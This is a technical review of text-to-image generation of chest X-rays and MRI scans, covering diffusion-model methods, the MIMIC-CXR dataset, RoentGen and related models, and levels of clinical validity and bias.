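# Generating Chest X-rays, MRI Scans and Radiology Reports from Text: Methods, Clinical Evidence and Risks

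## What a synthetic scan is, and what would make it clinically valid

A synthetic scan is a medical image that software computes, rather than one a machine records from a patient's body. Since 2022 the software has often been a generative model, a neural network trained on many real images to produce new ones of the same type. Given the sentence "large left pleural effusion" (a large buildup of fluid around the left lung), such a model returns a picture that most people would take for a hospital chest X-ray. Other models do the same for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and some write the accompanying radiology report.

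Researchers have not agreed on what counts as synthetic data. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* (Khosravi, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition that the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute proposed in 2022: data generated by a purpose-built model or algorithm to serve a data science task. This definition covers both images that depict no real person and images of a particular patient, and a doctor would need very different evidence before relying on each.

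### What real scans and reports contain

A chest X-ray machine sends a short burst of radiation through the chest to a detector. Bone absorbs much of it and appears white, muscle and organs appear grey, and air appears black, so healthy lungs are dark. Technologists usually take two views, one from the back and one from the side. The patient guide *Chest X-ray* (2024), which committees of the Radiological Society of North America and the American College of Radiology review, states that small cancers may not show on the image and that a blood clot in the lungs never does.

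One finding will serve as an example throughout this section. A pneumothorax is air that has got between the lung and the chest wall, so that the lung pulls away from the wall. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, gives the signs: a very thin, sharp white line marks the edge of the lung, and the space beyond it is darker and has none of the usual lung markings. Doctors call the pneumothorax small if the rim of air measures less than 2 cm and large if it measures more, according to StatPearls' *Acute Pneumothorax Evaluation and Treatment* (2025), a reference article for clinicians. Small ones often escape notice on an X-ray. The diagnosis can hang on one faint line, and the side matters too, since a drain on the wrong side does harm. (By convention the patient's left appears on the viewer's right.)

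MRI uses a magnetic field and radio waves, and one examination, called a study, produces several series of images. Each series is a sequence with its own contrast, so the same tissue can be bright in one and dark in another. The contrast depends mostly on T1 and T2, two measures of how long a tissue's hydrogen atoms take to settle after a radio pulse. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Tedyanto, Tini and Pramana, 2022) describes the common brain sequences. The fluid around the brain is dark on a T1 image and white on a T2 image. FLAIR resembles T2 but darkens the fluid, which makes disease beside it easier to see. Diffusion imaging measures how freely water moves and can show a stroke within minutes of an artery closing. Doctors may also inject gadolinium, a contrast agent that brightens tumours and inflamed tissue on T1 images.

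Radiologists compare these sequences with each other. A stroke that is visible on diffusion but not yet on FLAIR is probably only hours old, which can decide whether a clot-dissolving drug is still an option. But each sequence typically lasts several minutes (Peretti, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023, *Generating Synthetic Radiological Images with PySynthMRI*), and a full examination is hard on children and on anyone who cannot lie still.

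A radiologist's report has two main parts. The findings describe what is visible, for instance a thin line at the top of the left chest with a 1 cm rim of air beyond it. The impression says what the findings mean, in this case a small left pneumothorax. Software that writes reports can get one part right and the other wrong.

### The dataset behind most chest X-ray generators

Most models that generate chest X-rays were trained on MIMIC-CXR, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) introduced in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*. It holds 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients, all taken at one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, between 2011 and 2016. It covers patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department and includes all the chest X-rays they had at the hospital in that period.

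How the data was collected limits what a generator can learn from it. About a third of the images come from portable machines, which staff bring to patients in bed. Some images are crooked, cut off part of the chest or have black boxes where software has covered possible identifying text. Radiologists dictated the reports during ordinary work, with the reason for the examination and earlier images at hand, so a report may compare the current scan with one that the model never sees. *RTEX*, a paper on automatic captioning of X-ray examinations, notes that headings such as "history" or "technique" appear in only some reports. There are about three and a half studies per patient, so a careless split puts the same person in both the training set and the test set, which makes a model look better than it is.

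To protect privacy, Johnson and colleagues shifted every date into the years 2100 to 2200 and used software to replace identifying words in the reports with underscores. They checked 2,238 reports by hand, found that the software had missed 8 of 9,778 identifying words, and removed those 8. Researchers who want the data must complete a course on human subjects research and sign an agreement not to re-identify anyone. The hospital's review board waived the requirement for individual consent.

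### Four things that share a name

In text-only generation, a model produces an image from a typed prompt, with no scan as input. RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator from 2022, works this way. Like most current systems, it is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps. The resulting X-ray does not show a real patient's chest.

Image-conditioned generation starts from a prompt and a real scan. Khosravi and colleagues describe a case in which researchers erased the chest tubes from X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax and left the rest of each image unchanged. The resulting image is partly a record of a real patient and partly generated, and nothing in it shows which parts are which.

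Sequence completion uses the MRI sequences a patient did have to predict one that is missing or spoiled. Zhong and Xie (2024), in *Clinical applications of generative artificial intelligence in radiology*, list motives including shorter scans, lower costs and less gadolinium. Because the output is meant to show a particular patient, it can be wrong about that patient. In the stroke example, the difference between the diffusion image and FLAIR dates the stroke, but software that predicts FLAIR from the diffusion image has to infer that difference.

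In hospitals, "synthetic MRI" often means a fourth thing, and this one needs no generative model. The scanner measures T1, T2 and proton density (roughly, how much hydrogen the tissue holds) at every point, and software then calculates what any chosen sequence would have looked like. Peretti and colleagues give the general formula for the brightness $S$ of a point:

$$S = \left|\,PD\,\left(1-2e^{-TI/T_1}\right)\left(1-e^{-TR/T_1}\right)e^{-TE/T_2}\right|$$

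$PD$ is the proton density, and $TR$, $TE$ and $TI$ are timings that an operator would normally set on the scanner. A T2 image doesn't use the first bracket, and Peretti and colleagues set $TR$ to 8,000 milliseconds and $TE$ to 80. With equal proton density and round values for fluid ($T_1$ = 4,000, $T_2$ = 2,000) and white matter ($T_1$ = 800, $T_2$ = 80), the signal is 0.83 for fluid and 0.37 for white matter, so the fluid is bright, as it should be on T2. FLAIR uses the first bracket, which falls to zero when $TI$ is about 0.69 times $T_1$, so setting $TI$ to about 0.69 times the $T_1$ of fluid makes the fluid black.

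Every value in this kind of image comes from the patient, so its errors come from the measurements. In one woman, Peretti and colleagues replaced three conventional sequences, which took just under 12 minutes, with one 7-minute scan. The FLAIR image calculated from that scan did not darken fluid properly, partly because the scan measures T1 and T2 inaccurately where fluid is moving. Commercial versions include SyMRI and, on GE scanners, MAGiC.

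Using the word "synthetic" for both sequence completion and images generated from text causes confusion over approval. According to Khosravi and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared synthetic MRI products as image-processing software, on evidence that radiologists diagnosed equally well with synthetic and conventional images. They see this as a precedent for other synthetic data. The precedent suits sequence completion, where the result can be compared with a real scan of the same patient, but an image generated from text alone has no real scan to compare it with.

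### Hopes and fears

Researchers hope that generated images will supply examples of rare diseases, let hospitals share data without exposing patients, and give students more cases to learn from. Khosravi and colleagues describe a "model as a dataset" approach, in which a hospital would share a trained generator and keep the scans. Sequence completion might also reduce some patients' time in the scanner. But a generator can draw anatomy that is wrong or that the patient does not have, reproduce a real person's scan from its training data, or help someone forge evidence of an illness.

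### Five levels of validity

Clinical validity means that an image or report correctly represents the patient or disease it is meant to show. Much of the published evidence tests a weaker property or a different one. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tiers of evaluation: pixel fidelity, feature realism and clinical relevance. The third tier is too broad here because an image can help train a classifier and still mislead a doctor, so this report uses five levels to separate such cases.

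**The image looks real.** An image generated from the prompt "left pneumothorax" passes at this level if the ribs, heart and lungs look like a real person's, even if both lungs are healthy. Khosravi and colleagues regard human judgement as the gold standard here, but add that realism is subjective and that studies need readers with varied experience. Current generators do well at this level. Radiology Today, a trade magazine, reported on a study in the March 2026 issue of the journal *Radiology* in which radiologists could not easily tell AI-generated X-rays from real ones.

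**The image shows what the prompt says.** An image of a left pneumothorax must show a thin white line on the left with dark, unmarked space beyond it. In *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues (2023) asked RoentGen for a pneumothorax with chest tubes and for one without. The images meant to have no tubes contained fragments of tubes and no obvious pneumothorax. The paper includes only two images per prompt, too few to estimate an error rate. A likely cause is that doctors drain many pneumothoraces, so the condition and the tube often appear together in hospital images, and a model can learn them as one thing.

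**The image has the right effect on diagnostic AI.** A team might add a thousand synthetic images of left pneumothoraces to a classifier's training data and check whether it then finds more real ones. It might also use synthetic images to test a classifier, which was the purpose of erasing the chest tubes. If the classifier stops reporting a pneumothorax once the tube is gone, it was relying on the tube. Training on slightly wrong images may still improve a classifier, but if every image contains a tube, training on them may make it worse, even if they look convincing.

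**The image is true of a particular patient.** Text-only generation cannot reach this level because there is no patient. But if someone moves during an X-ray, software can redraw the blurred image as a sharp one. If the lung edge lies 1 cm from the chest wall and the redrawn image places it against the wall, the image hides the pneumothorax, even though it looks real and might make good training data. This kind of error is a particular worry because most chests have no pneumothorax, so the most likely reconstruction of a blurred image shows a normal chest.

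**Using the image improves care.** A missed pneumothorax can progress to shock or cardiac arrest, so a better image might save a life. But software that revealed many more small pneumothoraces could be right every time and still lead to chest tubes that patients did not need. StatPearls cites a randomised trial in moderate-to-large pneumothoraces that had arisen without injury or known lung disease, where watching and waiting was no worse than intervening and caused fewer serious adverse events. Only a study that follows patients can settle whether using the image improves care, and evidence of that quality is scarce in medical imaging AI generally. Gichoya and colleagues cite a review of 151 imaging AI products cleared by the FDA by November 2021, of which only 64% had used clinical data for validation.

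An image can meet a later level without fully meeting an earlier one. von Hessling, Sieber and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Image Quality and Reader Variability in 3D Synthetic Brain MRI*, found that physics-based synthetic MRI gave usable images, but some anatomy looked different from conventional MRI and radiologists had to get used to it. Such an image can represent the patient accurately without looking quite like a conventional scan. No single kind of study covers all five levels.

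| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open for a left pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Automated image measurements | The image looks real; in part, that it matches the prompt | Whether a radiologist would see the pneumothorax |
| Radiologists judging images | The image looks real and matches the prompt | Whether it is true of a patient, unless readers also have the real scan |
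| Experiments with diagnostic AI | The images help to train or test a classifier | Whether any single image is correct |
| Studies on patients' own scans | The image is true of the patient | Whether the patient fares better, unless the study follows up |
| Privacy tests | None of the five levels | Whether the image is medically right at all |

Privacy is a separate question from accuracy. A generated X-ray of a left pneumothorax could be anatomically perfect because it is a near-copy of a real patient's X-ray.

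## How a chest X-ray is generated from text

Most systems that generate chest X-rays from text are latent diffusion models. Like other diffusion models, they remove noise step by step, but they work on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. The prompt guides every step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design for everyday pictures. Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator based on this work, became the starting point for several X-ray generators. Its main parts are an autoencoder that compresses and restores images, a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, and a denoising network that generates the compressed image.

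### Compressing the image

An image of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour channels takes 786,432 numbers. (A chest X-ray is grey, so all three channels are identical.) The autoencoder compresses these into 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer, arranged in a grid of 64 × 64 cells with four numbers in each. This grid is called the latent. The denoising network works only on the latent, so training takes far less computation. After denoising, a decoder turns the latent back into pixels.

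Compression can lose faint findings. Each cell stands for a block of 8 × 8 pixels, roughly 6 mm of the patient if the image spans 40 cm, while the edge of a collapsed lung may be a line only a pixel or two wide. Each cell has four numbers, plus some information from neighbouring cells, to record its part of that line. How much detail is lost depends on the autoencoder. *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared real chest X-rays with the same images after they had passed through several autoencoders. On a standard scale of pixel accuracy, the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 39.2 decibels. The best, taken from a newer image generator called FLUX.2 and tuned on X-rays, scored 45.8, which means less than a quarter of the average squared error. Both scores are averages over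 the whole image, so they don't show whether a small pneumothorax would survive.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training starts by spoiling real images on purpose. The usual recipe comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), by Ho, Jain and Abbeel:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the latent of a real image, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $t$ counts the steps from clean to fully noisy. As $t$ increases, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so noise gradually replaces the image.

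Suppose one number in the latent is $x_0 = 0.8$ and the random draw is $\varepsilon = -0.5$. At a step where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, the noisy value is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times (-0.5) = 0.34$. Near the end of the noising process, where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, it is $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.995 \times (-0.5) \approx -0.42$, which is nearly all noise.

The denoising network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the prompt, and it has to predict the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error over all $n$ numbers in the latent:

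$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_i\right)^2$$

If the network predicts $-0.4$ in the example, that prediction adds 0.01 to the sum. Predicting the noise also gives a prediction of the image, because the noising formula can be solved for $x_0$. With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, the prediction of $-0.4$ gives $(0.34 + 0.24)/0.8 = 0.725$, close to the true 0.8. With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, the same error of 0.1 in the noise gives about $-0.2$, which is too far from 0.8 to be useful.

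The software therefore turns pure noise into a finished image gradually. It removes a little of the predicted noise, runs the network again on the slightly cleaner latent, and repeats. RoentGen takes 75 such steps. Early steps mostly determine the layout of the chest, and late ones add the detail. A different starting noise gives a different X-ray for the same prompt.

### Steering the image with words

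Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), accepts at most 77 of them, and turns each into a list of numbers, 768 in the first version. The denoising network reads these lists through cross-attention. At several of its layers, every cell of the grid compares itself with every token and takes a weighted average of what the tokens carry:

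$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

$Q$ comes from the image cells, $K$ and $V$ come from the tokens, and $d$ is the length of the lists being compared. The softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. If a cell at the base of the left lung gives high weight to "left" and "effusion", the network can shift its prediction so that white fluid appears there as it removes the noise. The network has to learn which side "left" refers to from pairs of images and reports, because the formula doesn't specify it.

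Cross-attention alone tends to give images that follow the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) proposed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, engineers replace some prompts with empty text, so that a single network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without one. During generation, the software runs the network both ways at every step and combines the results, here in the form that *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives:

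$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon(\text{no text}) + w\,\big(\varepsilon(\text{text}) - \varepsilon(\text{no text})\big)$$

The guidance scale $w$, which is 4 in RoentGen, sets how much guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect. If the network predicts 0.20 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.30 with it, guidance gives $0.20 + 4 \times 0.10 = 0.60$. In parts of the image that the prompt doesn't affect, the two predictions are equal and the result is the same as both.

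Ho and Salimans report that stronger guidance gives better-looking but less varied images. For a medical generator, less variety probably means more textbook effusions and fewer borderline ones. Guidance can also amplify accidental correlations in the training data. When Gichoya and colleagues asked RoentGen for a pneumothorax without chest tubes, it drew fragments of them. If a network has learned that images with "pneumothorax" in the report often contain a tube, the difference between its two predictions includes the tube as well as the collapsed lung, and a guidance scale of 4 multiplies both.

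### How RoentGen adapted Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion was trained on billions of captioned web images and contains little radiological knowledge. In *RoentGen* (2022), Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues tested how much of the model they had to retrain. They left the autoencoder unchanged because their earlier work had found it suitable for X-rays, and trained the denoising network and text encoder on MIMIC-CXR. They also switched off Stable Diffusion's safety filter because it kept flagging medical prompts by mistake. A version of the work later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*.

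The prompts came only from the impression section of each report, because the findings are longer and the 77-token limit would have excluded 40% of them, compared with 14% of impressions. The main training set had 38,009 X-rays, all taken from back to front, of which 1,413 were labelled pneumothorax. The model learned the general look of an X-ray within 1,000 training steps, which took about 20 minutes on 32 graphics processors. The best images came after 60,000 steps, which took a day.

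The text encoder greatly affects how closely generated X-rays resemble real ones. Chambon and colleagues compared versions of their model by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, where lower is closer. Training the denoising network and the text encoder together gave an FID of 3.6, compared with 9.2 for training the denoising network alone. When they trained a new denoising network from scratch with a fixed text encoder, replacing CLIP's encoder with SapBERT, a language model for biomedical terms, lowered the FID from 16.5 to 6.0. An encoder trained only on web captions evidently misses distinctions in radiology language, which a team can fix by tuning or replacing the encoder.

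The abstract also reports that training improved the encoder's representation of pneumothorax by 25%. To measure this, Chambon and colleagues took the text encoder out of the generator and scored how well it grouped reports by disease. In one version of the model, the pneumothorax score rose from 48.6 to 59.8, but the average over all conditions fell from 40.5 to 34.4, and that was the best result of any version. In the version with the best images, the pneumothorax score was almost unchanged at 48.4, while the score for fractures fell from 61.6 to 38.2. The encoder was losing general knowledge as it adapted, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The images improved anyway, presumably because the two networks had adapted to each other.

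Chambon and colleagues also showed that ordinary words control the side and size of a finding. They prompted the model for "Big right-sided pleural effusion with adjacent atelectasis" (atelectasis is collapsed lung tissue) and then for the same on the left. The model followed the radiological convention of showing the patient's right side on the left of the image. It learned all this without being explicitly programmed, from tens of thousands of reports in which doctors had written "right", "left", "small" and "large" about the matching images. But the team hand-picked one of four images per prompt for the main illustration, so it shows that this control is possible but not how often it fails.

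RoentGen's design also limits its images to a narrow range of grey values, so a doctor can't adjust the contrast to bring out bone or lung as on a real scan. Another limit is that all the chest X-rays used to train it came from one hospital.

### RoentGen-v2 and its race filter

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, introduced RoentGen-v2, which adds the patient's age, race and sex to the prompt. RoentGen did not require these details. The team fine-tuned a newer version of Stable Diffusion (2.1) on about 68,000 image-report pairs from MIMIC-CXR, roughly twice as many as for RoentGen. Each prompt gave the patient's details and then the report's impression, which GPT-4 shortened in the 6,072 cases where the prompt exceeded 77 tokens. The team trained for up to 60,000 steps but kept the version from step 10,000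 because its images were the closest to real ones and much later versions matched their prompts less well. Training to that step took about 14 GPU hours.

They then generated a large dataset for training disease classifiers, which improved the classifiers' accuracy. They turned each impression into eight prompts, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, and shifted the age by up to five years, for a total of 623,712 prompts. Three existing classifiers checked each image, which passed only if the predicted sex and race matched the prompt and the predicted age was within seven years of the prompt's. If an image failed, the software tried again up to three more times before dropping the prompt. It dropped 58,558 prompts (9.4%) and kept 565,154 images. Nearly all the dropped prompts failed on race, a few on age and none on sex.

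Moroianu and colleagues report how many images they kept for each group. Each group started with a quarter of the prompts because every impression went through all eight combinations, so subtraction gives the number lost from each group.

| Group named in the prompt | Real training images | Prompts | Images kept | Prompts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 45,102 | 155,928 | 155,728 | 200 |
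| Black | 13,685 | 155,928 | 155,653 | 275 |
| Hispanic | 5,521 | 155,928 | 155,870 | 58 |
| Asian | 2,452 | 155,928 | 97,903 | 58,025 |

Almost all the losses were among prompts for Asian patients, 37% of which failed four times in a row. The failure rate for a single image from these prompts was therefore between 37%, if the same prompts always fail, and 78%, if all are equally hard. Moroianu and colleagues attribute the failures to the small number of Asian patients in the training data and the lack of any direct sign of race on an X-ray. Scarcity can't fully explain them, because Hispanic patients were also scarce and had almost no losses. Errors by the race classifier may have contributed.

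The standard quality check did not reveal the problem. Before building the dataset, the team had measured that the race classifier agreed with the prompt on 98% of generated images. But only 14 of the 1,295 images in the validation set were of Asian patients, so a generator that got all 14 wrong could still have scored almost 99%.

Using a race classifier to reject synthetic images also changes which patients the dataset represents. The classifier was right about 95% of real X-rays, so about one real patient in twenty would have failed the check. The synthetic dataset has no counterparts to these patients, because the filter removed every image the classifier disagreed with, and its racial groups are therefore more distinct than those in a hospital. Nobody has established which image features such a classifier uses. If it relies partly on something incidental, such as how one type of machine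 renders contrast, the filter will favour images with that feature and strengthen its association with race. A disease classifier trained on the filtered images could then learn to tell the groups apart more easily, which is a problem for a dataset meant to make diagnosis fairer. Training the same disease classifier on unfiltered images would show how large the effect is.

The filter checked sex, race and age but not disease, so an image generated from "small left pneumothorax" could pass even if it showed two healthy lungs. The team had tested for findings only earlier, when it ran a diagnostic classifier on generated images to choose which version of the model to use. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing), averaged 0.81 on generated images and 0.88 on real ones.

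### Transformers, image tokens and chatbots

Stable Diffusion's denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image and then enlarges it again, passing detail from the shrinking stages to the enlarging ones. Many newer generators instead use a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. It splits the latent into small patches and exchanges information between all of them, so what it generates for the left lung can directly affect the right. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained one called RadiT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, from scratch on more than a million X-rays from seven public datasets.

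RadiT also replaces the noising process with rectified flow, which mixes image and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,\varepsilon + t\,x_0$, with $t$ now running from noise (0) to image (1). The network predicts the direction from noise to image, $x_0 - \varepsilon$. With the earlier values of $-0.5$ for the noise and 0.8 for the image, the halfway point is 0.15 and the direction is 1.3 all along the line. A straight path is easier to follow in a few large steps.

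RadiT takes 19 labels as input rather than sentences: age, sex, race, view, source dataset, and 14 categories such as pneumothorax, fracture and support devices. A user can ask for a pneumothorax in a 60-year-old woman, but can't specify that it is small or on the left. ChexGen, another model trained from scratch, also accepts masks and boxes that mark where a finding should go.

Autoregressive models, unlike diffusion models, generate an image as a sequence of codes. An image tokenizer first converts pictures into codes from a fixed list, much as a text tokenizer breaks up a sentence. A language model learns to predict each code from the ones before it, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. Because text and images are both sequences of codes, one model can interpret X-rays and generate them, as LLM-CXR (2024) does. On a public benchmark, its individual images often looked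 plausible, but together they covered only about 4% of the range of real ones by one measure.

General-purpose chatbots can also draw an X-ray on request, although their makers have announced no medical fine-tuning. OpenAI described the image generator it built into ChatGPT in 2025 as autoregressive. A few years earlier, general models did poorly at drawing X-rays. When Chambon and colleagues gave unmodified Stable Diffusion 5,000 real impressions, a diagnostic classifier identified the intended findings in the images no better than chance. Current chatbots have learned from far more images, which must have included some X-rays, but the companies don't publish which ones. X-rays on the open web come largely from teaching sites and articles, which favour clear cases, so a chatbot probably leans towards the classic appearance of a disease. Users also have less control, because a chatbot may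 reword a request before drawing it and may never show them the new wording.

### Editing a real X-ray

Image-conditioned generation uses the same networks but starts from a patient's scan. The simplest method adds noise to the scan's latent up to some middle step, then removes it under a new prompt. The noisy latent keeps 80% of the original's strength at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$ and 10% at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$. With little noise, the patient's ribs and heart stay in place, but a large finding also remains. Adding enough noise to change the finding also changes the patient's anatomy.

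A mask gives finer control. The user marks an area, and at every denoising step the software replaces everything outside it with the real scan, noised to the same level, so that only the marked area is new. This works well for edits such as erasing a chest tube, but less well for findings with distant effects. For example, a large pneumothorax can push the heart towards the other side, but an edit confined to one lung will leave the heart where it was.

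RadiT's software instead runs the model backwards from the real X-ray to the noise that would have produced it, changes a label, and runs the model forwards again. The recovered noise contains whatever the labels don't describe, such as the shape of the ribs, and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as the patient's identity.

Changing one label may require changing others, so the team worked with three lung specialists on a diagram of which labels cause which, and trained a small model on it to fill in the other labels. In the diagram, pneumothorax is a cause of support devices, because doctors put in a tube to treat it. Adding a pneumothorax may therefore add a device, but removing the device leaves the pneumothorax in place. RoentGen got this distinction wrong with its chest tubes. By contrast, RoentGen-v2's dataset breaks any link between race and disease in the prompts by giving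 every racial group exactly the same impressions.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues edited X-rays from 5,000 patients. The large RadiT, which works on a compressed version of the image (the latent), made the requested changes more reliably. A smaller model that works directly on pixels made weaker changes but preserved the patient's identity better. Compression seems to be part of the reason, since models that skip it generally preserved identity better in matched comparisons. The team acknowledges that there is no settled way to measure identity on an X-ray.

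### What prompts inherit from reports

Radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question rather than to describe a picture, and a generator trained on those reports also learns the habits that result. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation*, measured this in MIMIC-CXR reports that did not raise pneumothorax as a finding or a possibility. When the reason for the examination mentioned pneumothorax, 42.7% of these reports stated that there was none, compared with 9.1% when it did not. So two patients with the same normal lungs can get different text, and a RoentGen prompt does not include the reason for the examination, which would explain the difference.

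An impression may say "left pneumothorax" but leave out the chest tube visible in the X-ray, because the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knows about the tube. A generator trained on many pairs of X-rays and impressions like this can add a chest tube when the prompt mentions only a left pneumothorax. RoentGen's length limit adds another bias because it excluded the longest 14% of impressions, which probably described the most complicated patients.

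Negation causes a different problem, because text encoders represent "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" as similar when the two phrases share most of their content. *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (Durugöl, Wang et al., 2026) measured this similarity with a large modern text encoder. The median similarity between a finding and its negation was 0.84, where 1 means identical, while two different findings scored 0.55. That paper studied disease recognition on CT scans, and *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a similar confusion in a model that searches for chest X-rays. Neither tested a generator, but generators process prompts with the same kind of encoder, so "no chest tube" may well push the image towards showing a tube, and guidance would then amplify the effect. Users of diffusion models can partly address this with a negative prompt, which replaces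 the empty text in the guidance formula with the unwanted item so that the software steers away from it. This works only if the user knows in advance what to exclude.

Reports also contain things that a single image cannot show. In *JustLLMGRPO*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,352 prompts from MIMIC-CXR reports. Of these, 50.6% compared the image with an earlier one, in words such as "unchanged" or "stable", 26.7% expressed uncertainty, and 32.3% contained stock report phrasing. They had a small language model rewrite each prompt as a description of one image. With the rewritten prompts, FID fell from 54.2 to 27.6 with no change to the generator, a diffusion transformer called Sana that had already been adapted to X-rays.

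However, rewriting the prompts made the images match the original prompts less well, with a similarity score of 0.609 instead of 0.695. Cai and colleagues recovered the loss by training the rewriter on feedback from the finished images. In one of their examples, the image from the original prompt showed an effusion mainly on the right, which was the wrong side, and the image from the trained rewriter's prompt showed it on the correct side. Yet in an automatic check, only 90.3% of rewritten prompts kept the side stated in the original, although some of the rest may be harmless changes of wording. If a prompt for a left pneumothorax loses the word "left", the generator can put it on either side.

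Labels avoid some of this. RadiT has a separate category for missing information, so a report that never mentions pneumothorax does not have to be labelled negative for it. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues still list unstated negatives as a limitation, because their labels also come largely from reports.

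## How MRI is generated from text

Diffusion models can generate MRI scans in much the same way as chest X-rays, but the task is harder because there is more to get right and less training data. Some systems generate a scan from text alone. Others start from one of the patient's existing scans and use the text to specify a different sequence.

### Why MRI is harder than X-ray

A chest X-ray is a single flat image, while an MRI sequence is a stack of slices that must line up to form a volume. A prostate model described below generates volumes of 256 × 256 × 128 points (voxels), or 8.4 million, 32 times the number of pixels in a 512 × 512 X-ray. Generating one slice at a time takes less computation but does not ensure that a tumour's edges line up from one slice to the next. Developers of 3D models also have no equivalent of Stable Diffusion to build on, which *Imagining Alternatives* (Mohamed,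 Nichyporuk and colleagues, 2025) describes as a major limit on progress.

The sequences of one study must also show the same anatomy. If a text-only model generates a T1 image and then a FLAIR image, the two images normally show different people, and a tumour may be in a different lobe in each. A radiologist who compares sequences, for instance to estimate when a stroke began, could not use such a pair.

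Brightness in MRI has no fixed scale. In the earlier calculation of a T2 image, white matter had a signal of 0.37 at an echo time ($TE$) of 80 milliseconds. If the operator sets $TE$ to 100 instead, the signal falls to 0.29, so the same patient's white matter looks about a fifth darker, while fluid barely changes. Contrast also depends on the strength of the magnet, measured in tesla (T). T1 is longer in a stronger field, so identical timings give different contrast at 0.3T and 3T.

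Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026) found 21,660 different combinations of scanner settings in 169,634 brain volumes from two London hospital trusts (*Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*). A prompt that specifies only "T2" therefore leaves much of the image's appearance unspecified.

Finally, few public datasets pair MRI scans with reports. Hospitals have such pairs but seldom release them. *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026), for example, uses 24,770 pairs of brain scans and reports from a Shanghai hospital, but other researchers cannot download them. The largest exception is the recent *MR-RATE* dataset, whose Hugging Face page offers 705,254 brain and spine volumes from 98,334 studies, with reports, for non-commercial research. Most of the models below predate it. Each of its reports covers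 about seven volumes on average, so many sentences describe something that a given volume does not show.

### Starting from text alone

The simplest approach is to retrain Stable Diffusion on MRI slices, as RoentGen's developers did with X-rays. Fan and Lyu (2025), in *MRI Image Generation Based on Text Prompts*, used 15,582 brain slices, 6,912 from a 0.3T scanner and 8,670 from 3T scanners, split equally between T1, T2 and FLAIR. Their prompts gave the field strength, slice position and contrast, but never a disease.

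Fan and Lyu tried two ways of training. The first was DreamBooth, which ties a new subject to a rare word. Every image in a DreamBooth run shares one prompt, so they had to train six models, one for each combination of contrast and field strength. The second was to retrain the denoising network on slices that each had their own prompt, which lets a single model cover all six combinations.

DreamBooth lowered the FID from 317 to 246 when Fan and Lyu measured it with a network trained on everyday photographs, and from 39.9 to 17.6 when they used CLIP. An FID is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which network was used, and the figures in different MRI papers are rarely comparable. Fan and Lyu also trained a classifier to tell MRI contrasts apart. With few real training images, adding synthetic ones raised its accuracy from 71% to 96%. This is good evidence that the generator learned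 what FLAIR looks like, but it doesn't show whether the generator can depict disease.

In *Controllable Text-to-Image Synthesis for Multi-Modality MR Images*, Kim, Na and colleagues added disease information to the prompt and tried to make images from different sequences match. They trained a latent diffusion model on slices from 484 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, in four sequences: T1, T1 after gadolinium, T2 and FLAIR. Every prompt used the same template, which gave the sequence and whether the tumour had an IDH gene mutation, which affects the patient's outlook.

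The model also takes an outline drawing of the slice made by an edge detector. A copy of part of the denoising network processes this drawing and passes its output to the original network through layers whose weights start at zero. The copy therefore has no effect at first and gains influence as training adjusts those weights. To make a matching set of images, the user keeps the outlines and the starting noise fixed and changes only the name of the sequence.

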